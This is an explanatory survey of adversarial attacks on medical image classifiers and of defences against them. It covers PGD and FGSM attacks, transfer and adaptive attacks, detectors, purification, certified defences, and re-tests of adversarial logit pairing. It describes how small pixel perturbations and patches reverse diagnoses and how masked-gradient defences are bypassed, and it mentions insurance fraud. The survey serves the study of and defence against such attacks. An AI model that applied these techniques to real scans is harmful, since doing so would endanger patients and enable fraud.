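# Defending medical image classifiers against adversarial attacks: why general defences have not scaled, and whether domain-specific ones work

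## How adversarial examples and the defences against them work

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each of several labels. For a chest X-ray, the labels might be "pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) and "no finding". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the outputs match the labels that doctors gave to a large collection of past images.

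An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Two research groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, described such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues attacked classifiers of retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019). Researchers have proposed many defences since 2013. Most are general and apply to any image. A domain-specific defence relies on properties of one kind of image, such as the fixed positioning of a chest X-ray.

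### Four kinds of medical image

For a chest X-ray, the patient usually stands against a flat detector, breathes in and holds still while a tube sends a short burst of X-rays through the chest. Bone and fluid absorb more X-rays than air-filled lung, so they appear paler. The heart, ribs and diaphragm sit in much the same place from one patient to the next in the resulting image, which is a single greyscale shadow of the chest. Computed tomography (CT) also uses X-rays, but the tube circles the patient, and a computer uses the many angles to calculate how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs them. It produces a stack of cross-sections on a brightness scale with fixed points for water and air.

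The other two are colour photographs. A fundus photograph shows the retina, with the optic nerve and blood vessels inside a round frame. A camera with a low-power microscope takes it through the pupil, using a flash. Doctors use it to find diabetic eye disease, among other things. Dermoscopy is photography of a skin lesion through a magnifying, specially lit lens held on or just above the skin. Polarised light or a film of fluid reduces glare from the surface. A mole has no natural upright position, and hair, skin tone and zoom all vary. Finlayson and colleagues allowed for some of this variation when training their classifiers by rotating fundus and skin images through the full 360 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for X-rays.

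They also pointed out that medical imaging as a whole is far more standardised than everyday photography, which they thought made it easier to attack. An altered scan has to work only once, as a file, while an altered road sign has to work from many angles and in changing light.

### How a small change adds up

*Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formal definition. For an image x with correct label y and a model f, an adversarial example is x′ = x + δ such that f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε. The added pattern δ is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The budget usually caps the change to any one pixel value on a 0 to 1 scale, though some papers cap the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation or the number of pixels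 that change. An ordinary image file has 256 brightness levels, so a per-pixel budget of 0.02 is about five levels. Many papers write budgets as fractions such as 8/255, or about 0.031.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a per-pixel cap is a crude model of what a real attacker would do. They argue that it is still useful because a model that fails under this cap will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They add that not every error matters equally. Someone defending a malware filter cares about malicious files that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless files that are flagged as malicious. In medicine both kinds of error can matter, since a missed melanoma harms the patient and a false diagnosis can support a fraudulent bill.

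A linear classifier shows how changing each input by only five brightness levels can be enough to reverse a diagnosis. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and the classifier gives a skin lesion a score of 2, which is a probability of 0.88 that it is malignant. An attacker with a budget of 0.02, or about five brightness levels, lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00002, but together they lower it by 150,528 × 0.00002, or about 3.0. The score drops from 2 to −1, and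 the probability from 0.88 to about 0.27.

Random noise of the same size per pixel has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02, most of the changes cancel, and the remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The typical shift is 0.00002 × 388, or about 0.008. A classifier can therefore classify a grainy scan correctly and still fail on an attacked one that looks cleaner.

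*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that changing each pixel by at most ε can shift a linear model's score by ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs. The attacker therefore gains as images get larger, even though the change to any one pixel stays the same. On MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong when ε was 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training a network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, and it still got 86.2% wrong.

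The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model, but for a deep network it is only an intuition about why having many inputs helps the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that assumption, reporting that networks bend more along the attacked direction than along a random one.

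### Projected gradient descent

With a deep network the attacker cannot read the best change off the weights and has to search for it. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It repeats a single step many times:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

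Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. Training pushes the loss down, and the attacker pushes it up. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each input, giving how fast the loss would rise if that input went up slightly. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every input with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step α. Π is the projection: if an input has strayed more than ε from its original value, the projection puts it back at the edge of the permitted range. (The word "descent" is there because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

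On the linear classifier, the gradient always points the same way, so one step of size ε is enough. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed using the same single step on networks and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a network, the gradient changes as the image moves, so many small steps, as in projected gradient descent (PGD), work better. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their conjecture covers ordinary networks and networks trained to resist PGD, but not defences that interfere with the gradient itself.

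### What the attacker has

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but may be able to submit images and observe the answers, or may have only a similar set of scans. Black-box attackers usually train a substitute model, craft images that fool it, and send those images to the real target. This often works because an image that fools one model can fool others, a property listed as transferability in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). Finlayson and colleagues noted that nearly all the successful published medical classifiers started from the same few pretrained networks, which should make a good substitute easier to build. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box attackers, who have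 partial knowledge of the model, and no-box attackers, who have neither knowledge of it nor direct access to it.

Researchers mostly test defences against white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters, even though few outsiders will ever have the parameters of a hospital's model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with an old principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret, because methods leak. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box attacker, who lacks the parameters, but the converse does not hold.

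In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against the model and the defence together. An attacker who has the classifier's parameters but does not know that a detector (a separate test for attacked images) is also in use is not mounting an adaptive attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods, one of which adds an eleventh class, "attacked", to a network that sorts handwritten digits into ten. When the attacker was unaware of the extra class, the network caught 98.5% of the attacked digits. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the perturbations had to grow by only about 10%.

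Other defences failed too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* broke seven in 2018, all of which had made the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find those examples, and the model looks robust until someone searches for them another way. By 2020 most authors knew that they had to try adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose authors had done so. Those authors' attacks had been incomplete, and no single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

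### What a score measures

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would count an image as correct only if no permitted change could produce an error. Nobody can check every permitted change to a large image, so researchers report the result of the best attack they have tried, and the true figure may be lower. How much lower depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one network to resist PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it at a fixed budget of 8/255:

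| Attack on the network of Mądry and colleagues | Does the attacker have its parameters? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD on a copy with ordinary training, then transferred | No | 86.0% |
| PGD on a second copy with robust training, then transferred | No | 64.2% |
| FGSM, one step | Yes | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Yes | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | Yes | 45.8% |

A paper could truthfully report this network as 86% robust or 46% robust. The budget matters as much as the attack, since almost any model looks good when the budget is tiny and none can be good when it is huge. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which cannot reflect real robustness because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Carlini and colleagues recommend raising the budget until accuracy falls to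 the level of guessing, and if it never falls that far, the attack is broken.

Detectors need another measure because they return a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a test scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a detector, the positive cases are attacked images, so an AUROC of 0.9 means that the attacked image gets the higher score in about nine out of ten random pairs of one attacked and one clean image. Researchers also use AUROC for diagnosis, with diseased images as the positive cases. A successful attack can drive the diagnostic AUROC well below 0.5, which means that healthy patients usually score higher than sick ones.

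An AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the full ROC curve for defences that reject images. When Carlini and Wagner tested the eleventh-class defence on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacked images meant flagging 40% of clean ones. In a clinic where attacks are rare, that would mean about 400 false alarms per thousand scans. An AUROC also measures performance only against the attacks in the test set. If those attacks were made without knowledge of the detector, the AUROC does not show how well it would detect attacks by someone who knows about it.

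### The four families of defence

Most defences belong to one of four families: adversarial training, detectors, purification and certified defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews them and concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. At each update, the training program runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as minimising, over the parameters, the largest loss that the attacker can cause within the budget. The method requires several extra passes through the network per update and loses some accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network in the table scored 87.3% on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same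 design with ordinary training. Small networks could not learn the harder task and gave every image the same label. To work, an adversarially trained model has to keep a high robust accuracy against attacks that are stronger than and different from the one used in training, at a budget that matters, and remain accurate enough on clean images for a doctor to want it. Training against FGSM alone does not achieve this when the budget is large, because the network learns to handle only that attack and remains vulnerable to PGD.

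A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and, before or after classification, flags images that have probably been attacked. It may be a second neural network trained to separate clean images from attacked ones, or a statistical test. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) requires the system to classify the clean image correctly and, for every change within the budget, either to raise the alarm or to give the right label. A detector that flags everything fails because it also rejects clean images. Tramèr proved that a detector meeting this standard at budget ε would yield a classifier that is robust at ε/2. Given an attacked image within ε/2 of the clean original, this classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the attacked one for any that the detector lets through, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because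 the original is among the candidates. The label is correct because every candidate lies within ε of the original, where the detector passes only correctly classified images. The search is far too slow to run, but the result is useful for checking claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, while the best known at the time had about 79%. Of the fourteen published detectors Tramèr examined, twelve implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

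Purification processes an image to remove a possible perturbation before classification. Simple versions blur the image, while the strongest recent ones use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) add random noise to the suspect image to mask the attacker's pattern, then use the diffusion model to rebuild a clean picture. There must be enough noise to mask the attack, but not so much that the image's content is lost too. They reported robust accuracy up to 7.68 percentage points above adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, when tested against attackers who computed gradients through the whole process. *DiffAttack* (2023) later reported successful attacks designed specifically for diffusion purification. A purifier works only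 if it and the classifier together withstand an attacker who targets both, and if it preserves the diagnostic information in clean images. The second condition is harder to meet in medicine because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the diagnostic part of an image may occupy only a few pixels, which a purifier can remove along with the attack.

A certified defence guarantees mathematically that no change below a stated size alters the prediction, so later attacks cannot break that guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain one by classifying many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and returning the most common label. The larger the majority for that label, the larger the changes the guarantee covers. Because the number of copies is finite, the guarantee has a small, adjustable chance of error. It covers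 only whether the prediction stays the same, so a wrong diagnosis can also be certified. To be useful, a certified defence has to be correct on most images and cover changes as large as a real attacker could make unnoticed. On ImageNet, one of their classifiers was correct and certified on 49% of images for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, with 67% accuracy on clean images. At length 3, the best figure was 12%, with 44% accuracy on clean images. The attack on the linear classifier above, which changes every input by 0.02, has a length of about 7.8.

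## The 2018 attacks on three medical classifiers and the case for domain-specific defences

Finlayson and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint in April 2018, days after the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the sale of a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a clinician's input. They wanted to know whether attacks that worked against classifiers of everyday photographs would also work against the kind that hospitals might soon buy.

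The 2018 attacks targeted three classifiers built for the study, each modelled on a well-known published system. The first decided whether a fundus photograph showed diabetic retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels of the retina) severe enough for a referral. The second distinguished chest X-rays with a pneumothorax from those with no finding, and the third distinguished melanomas from benign moles in dermoscopy images. All three started from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and were then trained for their medical tasks on public collections of labelled images.

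The main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02. Finlayson and colleagues ran it both white-box and black-box. The substitute in the black-box version was a separately trained network of the same design.

They also tried adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that cover part of an image. The attacker computes one pattern from the whole training set, testing it at many positions and angles, and can then add it to any image. A patch might succeed just by hiding the diseased area or by looking like disease. To control for this, they also pasted in patches from real images that the classifier had placed most confidently in the target class.

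The table gives the accuracy on each set of test images, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Test images | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |
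| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |

White-box PGD made all three classifiers misclassify every image, with an average confidence of 100%. Even under the transferred attacks, average confidence stayed above 90%, about the same as on clean images, so a doctor who checked the confidence score would have had no warning.

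None of the three classifiers had any defence, but the skin classifier held up best under transferred PGD, with 37.9% accuracy, even though the more standardised chest X-rays might be expected to be easier to protect. That accuracy overstates how well the skin classifier still separated melanomas from benign moles. Its AUROC of 0.071 means that a melanoma received a higher score than a benign mole in only about 7% of pairs. If the classifier had correctly labelled 37.9% of the melanomas and 37.9% of the moles, those images alone would have put at least 14% of pairs (0.379 × 0.379) in the correct order. Most of its correct answers must therefore have come from one of the two labels. Accuracy was also misleading for the natural patch on chest X-rays. It stayed at 92.1% while the AUROC fell almost to chance, which can happen only when one label is much more common than the other.

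The order also depends on the attack. Transferred patches left the skin classifier with the lowest accuracy of the three. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) transferred attacks between convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) and also found skin images the easiest target and chest X-rays the hardest. This is weak evidence because their networks had no training on medical images.

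### What makes medicine different

Finlayson and colleagues listed several features that they thought set medicine apart, most of which help the attacker. One is that the correct answer is often uncertain, because specialists disagree about what an image shows. An attacker can pick borderline cases, where no reviewer could prove the classifier wrong.

Borderline cases are also the easiest to attack. The linear classifier described earlier gave a skin lesion a score of 2, and reversing that diagnosis takes a budget of just over 0.013. A lesion with a score of 0.2 needs a tenth as much. In an ordinary image file, changing about a third of the pixel values by one brightness level would be enough.

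Uncertain diagnoses also make defence harder. Adversarial training and measurements of robust accuracy both need a correct label for every attacked image. If two dermatologists would label a mole differently, a defence that keeps the prediction steady may be preserving a wrong diagnosis.

Retinas, X-rays and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and catch a fraudster who submits a picture of somebody else's melanoma. An adversarial example passes this check because it is still an image of the right patient.

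The shared pretrained networks, which Finlayson and colleagues expected to make transfer easier, are something that researchers can test directly. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, did so for fundus photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They started some networks from ImageNet and others from random parameters, then transferred attacks between networks of the same design. These are the AUROCs before and after the attack:

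| How target and substitute both started | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ImageNet | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| From random parameters | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |

Shared pretraining made the attack far more damaging on fundus photographs and somewhat more damaging on X-rays, but less damaging on lymph-node images, where pretraining had not improved accuracy on clean images. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network that gains more from ImageNet pretraining also retains more of it, and so more closely resembles other networks that started from the same weights. A developer can therefore remove some of this weakness by starting from random parameters, but on fundus photographs that would have lowered the AUROC on clean images from 0.94 to 0.86.

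They also pointed out that earlier transfer tests on medical images, including the one by Finlayson and colleagues, had given the attacker the target's own training data, such as a hospital's private scans, which an outsider would not usually have. When the networks started from random parameters, training the substitute on a separate set of about as many images raised the target's AUROC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56 for fundus photographs and from 0.48 to 0.56 for X-rays. The 2018 transfer attacks were close to the best case for a black-box attacker because the substitute and the target had the same design, pretraining and data.

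Finlayson and colleagues thought standardised image capture made attacks easier, but they also gave it as the reason to expect good defences. They did not explain how those defences would work. Presumably, if clean images closely resemble one another, a defence can learn what a normal one looks like and then remove or flag anything else. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* mentions only the drawback, citing the survey by Dong and colleagues for the view that standardised images may be more vulnerable.

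There is one hint that X-rays might favour the defender. Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations of the same size were easier to see on X-rays than on the other two kinds of image. However, they judged this by eye and suggested that the difference could come from colour, contrast, resolution and smoothness, none of which depends on how the patient stands.

### Where the hope for domain-specific defences came from

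The argument for domain-specific defences takes up only a few sentences near the end of the preprint. General defences had combined high accuracy with strong robustness on small collections such as MNIST, but not at the scale of ImageNet. (The May 2018 version quoted figures for adversarial logit pairing, a general defence tested on ImageNet, but the later version does not.) But preprocessing designed for a particular dataset had been "highly effective on some datasets". Because medical images are so standardised, Finlayson and colleagues thought defences designed for medicine were a promising area for research.

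They supported the claim about preprocessing with a single citation, to a paper about handwriting. In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) asked whether an attack on a handwritten cheque would still work after the cheque was scanned. They attacked 10,000 MNIST digits with FGSM and another 10,000 with a variant that uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign. Their network misclassified all of them. They then imitated the small errors of a scanner. Moving each FGSM digit one pixel to the right raised accuracy to 65%, while cropping and resizing it raised accuracy to 78%. Adding up the network's predictions for five different crops gave 91%.

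Binarising, which turns every pixel either black or white, restored accuracy to 99.24% on both sets, slightly higher than the 98.96% the network scored on clean digits.

Rounding works so well because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. A moderate change to a white pixel leaves it closer to white than to black, so rounding removes the change. The attacks were also weak. For the FGSM digits, the attacker had increased the perturbation only until the network misclassified the image, so a small disturbance could reverse the error. The attacks also did not take the preprocessing into account.

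Graese and colleagues tested no medical images. Their only other experiment used 15,000 attacked ImageNet photographs, which they did not binarise. A combination of shifting, noise, blurring and cropping restored accuracy to 63%.

They also ruled out the kind of attacker that Finlayson and colleagues had in mind. Their argument depends on a camera or scanner capturing the image after the attack, and they say in their closing paragraph that it does not cover someone who submits a file directly, for example to change the amount paid into their own bank account. The same exclusion applies to a dermatologist who alters a photograph before sending it to an insurer. The paper supports a claim about scanned handwriting under weak attacks, but gives almost no reason to expect success in medicine.

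A month after the preprint appeared, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) published a much better test of dataset-specific preprocessing, *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced each pixel with the nearest entry in a short list of permitted values. They fitted the list to each dataset by taking the most common pixel value, discarding every value close to it, and repeating. Their attacker knew the list. This rounding gives PGD no useful gradient, so the attacker rounded normally when running the classifier but used a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

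With two permitted values, accuracy under attack on MNIST rose from 0% to 75% for an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 97.2% for an adversarially trained one. The preprocessing added little to adversarial training on more complicated images. With 300 permitted colours, accuracy under attack rose from 45.5% to 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.3% to 75.3% on photographs of traffic signs. On ImageNet it rose from 5.2% to 16.0% at best.

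Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how pixel values are distributed. MNIST pixels cluster near 0 and 1, so two permitted values keep nearly all the information, and an attacker has to change most pixels by a large amount before they round differently. The colours in a photograph are spread out, so a short list of permitted colours loses too much of the picture. With two colours, a CIFAR-10 network retrained on the simplified images classified only 68.5% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% normally. Making the list long enough to preserve the picture puts the permitted colours so close together that a small change can push many pixels from one to the next.

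They did not test medical images either, but their explanation gives some idea of how binarising would affect them. Making every patient stand in the same position does not sort the brightness values into separate groups. The greys of a chest X-ray run continuously from air to bone, and the edge of a collapsed lung may be only a thin, faint line, which binarising would probably erase. CT has a fixed brightness scale, but its values are also continuous. A defence might use the fixed position of the heart and ribs in some other way, but neither paper tried that.

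Researchers still make the case for specialised defences. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls for strategies suited to each kind of scan, though it reports that preprocessing has had limited success. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) concludes from its experiments that simple preprocessing is unlikely to be enough.

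### The *Science* article

In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues published a policy article in *Science*, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. It draws on the same experiment but does not mention standardised capture or defences designed for medicine. The 2019 version of the preprint kept the passage on these defences, so the omission does not mean the researchers had changed their minds. But readers of the shorter and more prominent article would have come away with a gloomier view of defences.

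Finlayson and colleagues stress that general defences make classifiers noticeably less accurate. In a hospital, that loss of accuracy would affect every patient, even if no one ever attacked the system. If a diagnostic classifier lost as much accuracy as the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, it would make 79 more mistakes per thousand ordinary scans. Finlayson and colleagues also note that hospital software is slow to update and that doctors often cannot agree on the right diagnosis, as with a mole that no individual could definitively call benign or cancerous.

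They also describe an attack that a per-pixel budget does not cover. In one of their illustrations, rotating a photograph of a mole changes the classifier's answer from benign to malignant. They regard this as an ethical grey area, because a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle. Rotating a chest X-ray would be easier to notice, because the patient would appear to be lying sideways.

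Finlayson and colleagues called early work on robust training and data processing promising, but they did not expect sufficiently resistant classifiers soon. For the short term, they suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture to show whether anyone later altered the file. Fingerprinting would not stop every attack in their experiment. They had noted in the preprint that someone could attach an adversarial patch to the camera lens. The fingerprint would then match the attacked image.

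## A general defence that failed at full image scale: adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

In May 2018, Finlayson and colleagues cited 27.9% accuracy under white-box PGD and 46.7% under black-box PGD as the state of the art in defending ImageNet classifiers. Both figures came from adversarial logit pairing, a general defence that three Google researchers had published that March. ImageNet networks usually work on pictures of at least 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for CIFAR-10. The ResNet-50 networks behind the 2018 medical classifiers also take 224 by 224 pictures as standard, so a defence that held up on ImageNet would have been a natural candidate for hospitals. But by July 2018, another group had reduced the white-box accuracy to 0.6%.

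### How logit pairing works

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adversarial training teaches a network to label both a photograph of a cat and its attacked copy "cat", but it doesn't teach the network that the copy is closer to that photograph than to any other picture of a cat. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to teach this too by penalising the network for differences between the two images' logits.

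For each update, the training program takes a batch of m clean photographs and runs PGD on each to make an attacked copy, pushing it towards a chosen wrong label. It computes the usual training loss J, adds the pairing penalty, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖ z(xᵢ) − z(x̃ᵢ) ‖²

Here z(x) is the list of logits for an image x, x̃ᵢ is the attacked copy of xᵢ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the version Kannan and colleagues recommended, J covers both the clean and the attacked photographs. They supposed that the penalty would make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, but did not test this.

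The reported accuracy on ImageNet under white-box attack was 0.7% with ordinary training, 3.9% with adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked photographs, and 27.9% with logit pairing. With logit pairing, accuracy on clean photographs was 72%, compared with 78% for an undefended network of the same design in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

The attacks behind the 27.9% were fairly short. The budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, but PGD took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Those steps could move a pixel by at most 20/255 in total, only slightly more than the budget, which left little room to correct a bad start. Every attack was also targeted, meaning it aimed for one particular wrong label. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because ImageNet has many near-identical categories, and confusing two breeds of dog is not much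 of a security failure. But targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so resisting them is weaker evidence of robustness. For a medical classifier with two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong label.

Ensemble adversarial training, an earlier defence that trains on attacks borrowed from other networks, had a slightly higher black-box score in the paper's own table, at 47.1%. It had scored 66.6% before Kannan and colleagues attacked it with images crafted on their own network. A black-box score depends heavily on which substitute network the attacker uses.

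### The re-tests

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested the published ImageNet network using the code released with it. Increasing the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. When they allowed up to 1,000 steps at the original perturbation budget, the network classified 0.6% of the photographs correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6%. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 labels.

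Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual photographs. Around some of them, the loss surface was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. PGD took longer to find an adversarial example there, but it still found one. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result, but said that the numbers in their paper came from other networks, which they had not released, so outsiders could not check the 27.9%.

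A second re-test gave more favourable results for logit pairing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, pointed out that the released network had learned its labels only from clean photographs, with the pairing penalty added, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues tried several combinations on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures and fewer labels. Their short attack was a single PGD run of 10 steps. Their long attack was 100 runs of 400 steps each from different random starting points, and a photograph counted as correct only if the network still classified it correctly after every run. Both attacks were targeted, with a budget of 16/255.

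| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Clean | Short attack | Long attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Released network (clean photographs, with pairing) | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half attacked photographs | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked photographs, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All attacked photographs | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All attacked photographs, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

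The released network looked like the best of the five defended networks under the short attack but was the worst under the long one. Its high clean accuracy is partly due to earlier training on the full ImageNet collection. Pairing helped the network trained on an even mix of clean and attacked photographs, but training only on attacked photographs, without pairing, did better still. Adding pairing to that training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 4.2 points.

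On MNIST, the same researchers found that a network with pairing but no other adversarial training kept 88.9% accuracy against their longest attack, slightly more than adversarial training did, so anyone who had tested the idea only on handwritten digits would have concluded that it worked.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

The released logit-pairing network had mainly made its adversarial examples harder to find, a failure that researchers call gradient masking. The masking was an accidental result of training. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, and broke seven whose design caused the masking.

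Some of the seven put the image through an operation such as rounding, which an attacker can get past by using a smooth approximation, as Chen and colleagues did. Other defences altered the image or the network at random on every run, so the gradient from a single run was unreliable and the attacker had to average over many. A few used such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large, which the attacker could avoid by reformulating the search.

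Without added adversarial training, six of the defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy at the budgets their own authors had chosen. The seventh, an MNIST defence, kept 55%. Two of the seven had been reported as robust on ImageNet, and both fell to 0%. One cleaned up the image, and the other resized and padded it at random. Only two of the nine defences did not mask gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and a variant kept 15% at half that budget.

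The same paper lists warning signs of masking: one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. Logit pairing did not show the second sign, since its reported accuracy was lower under white-box attack than under black-box attack, and it took a longer attack to expose the problem.

### The cost in computing power

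Adversarial training with long attacks takes a lot of computation because it runs an attack on every image in every update. Each attack step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient, and the update itself needs one more of each. Training with K attack steps therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is about eight times as much for seven steps and eleven times as much for ten.

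That multiplier applies to training that already takes much more computation on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images, so one pass through the training set takes over a thousand times as much computation for the same convolutional network. Kannan and colleagues used 53 graphics cards for about six days, or roughly 7,600 card-hours, to train one network.

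They also proposed two alternatives that take little computation and need no attacked images. One, logit squeezing, penalises large logits and adds random noise to the training images. They reported 86.4% accuracy under white-box PGD on MNIST. When Mosbach and colleagues trained their own version, its accuracy was 70.6% under the standard attack and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts of a longer one.

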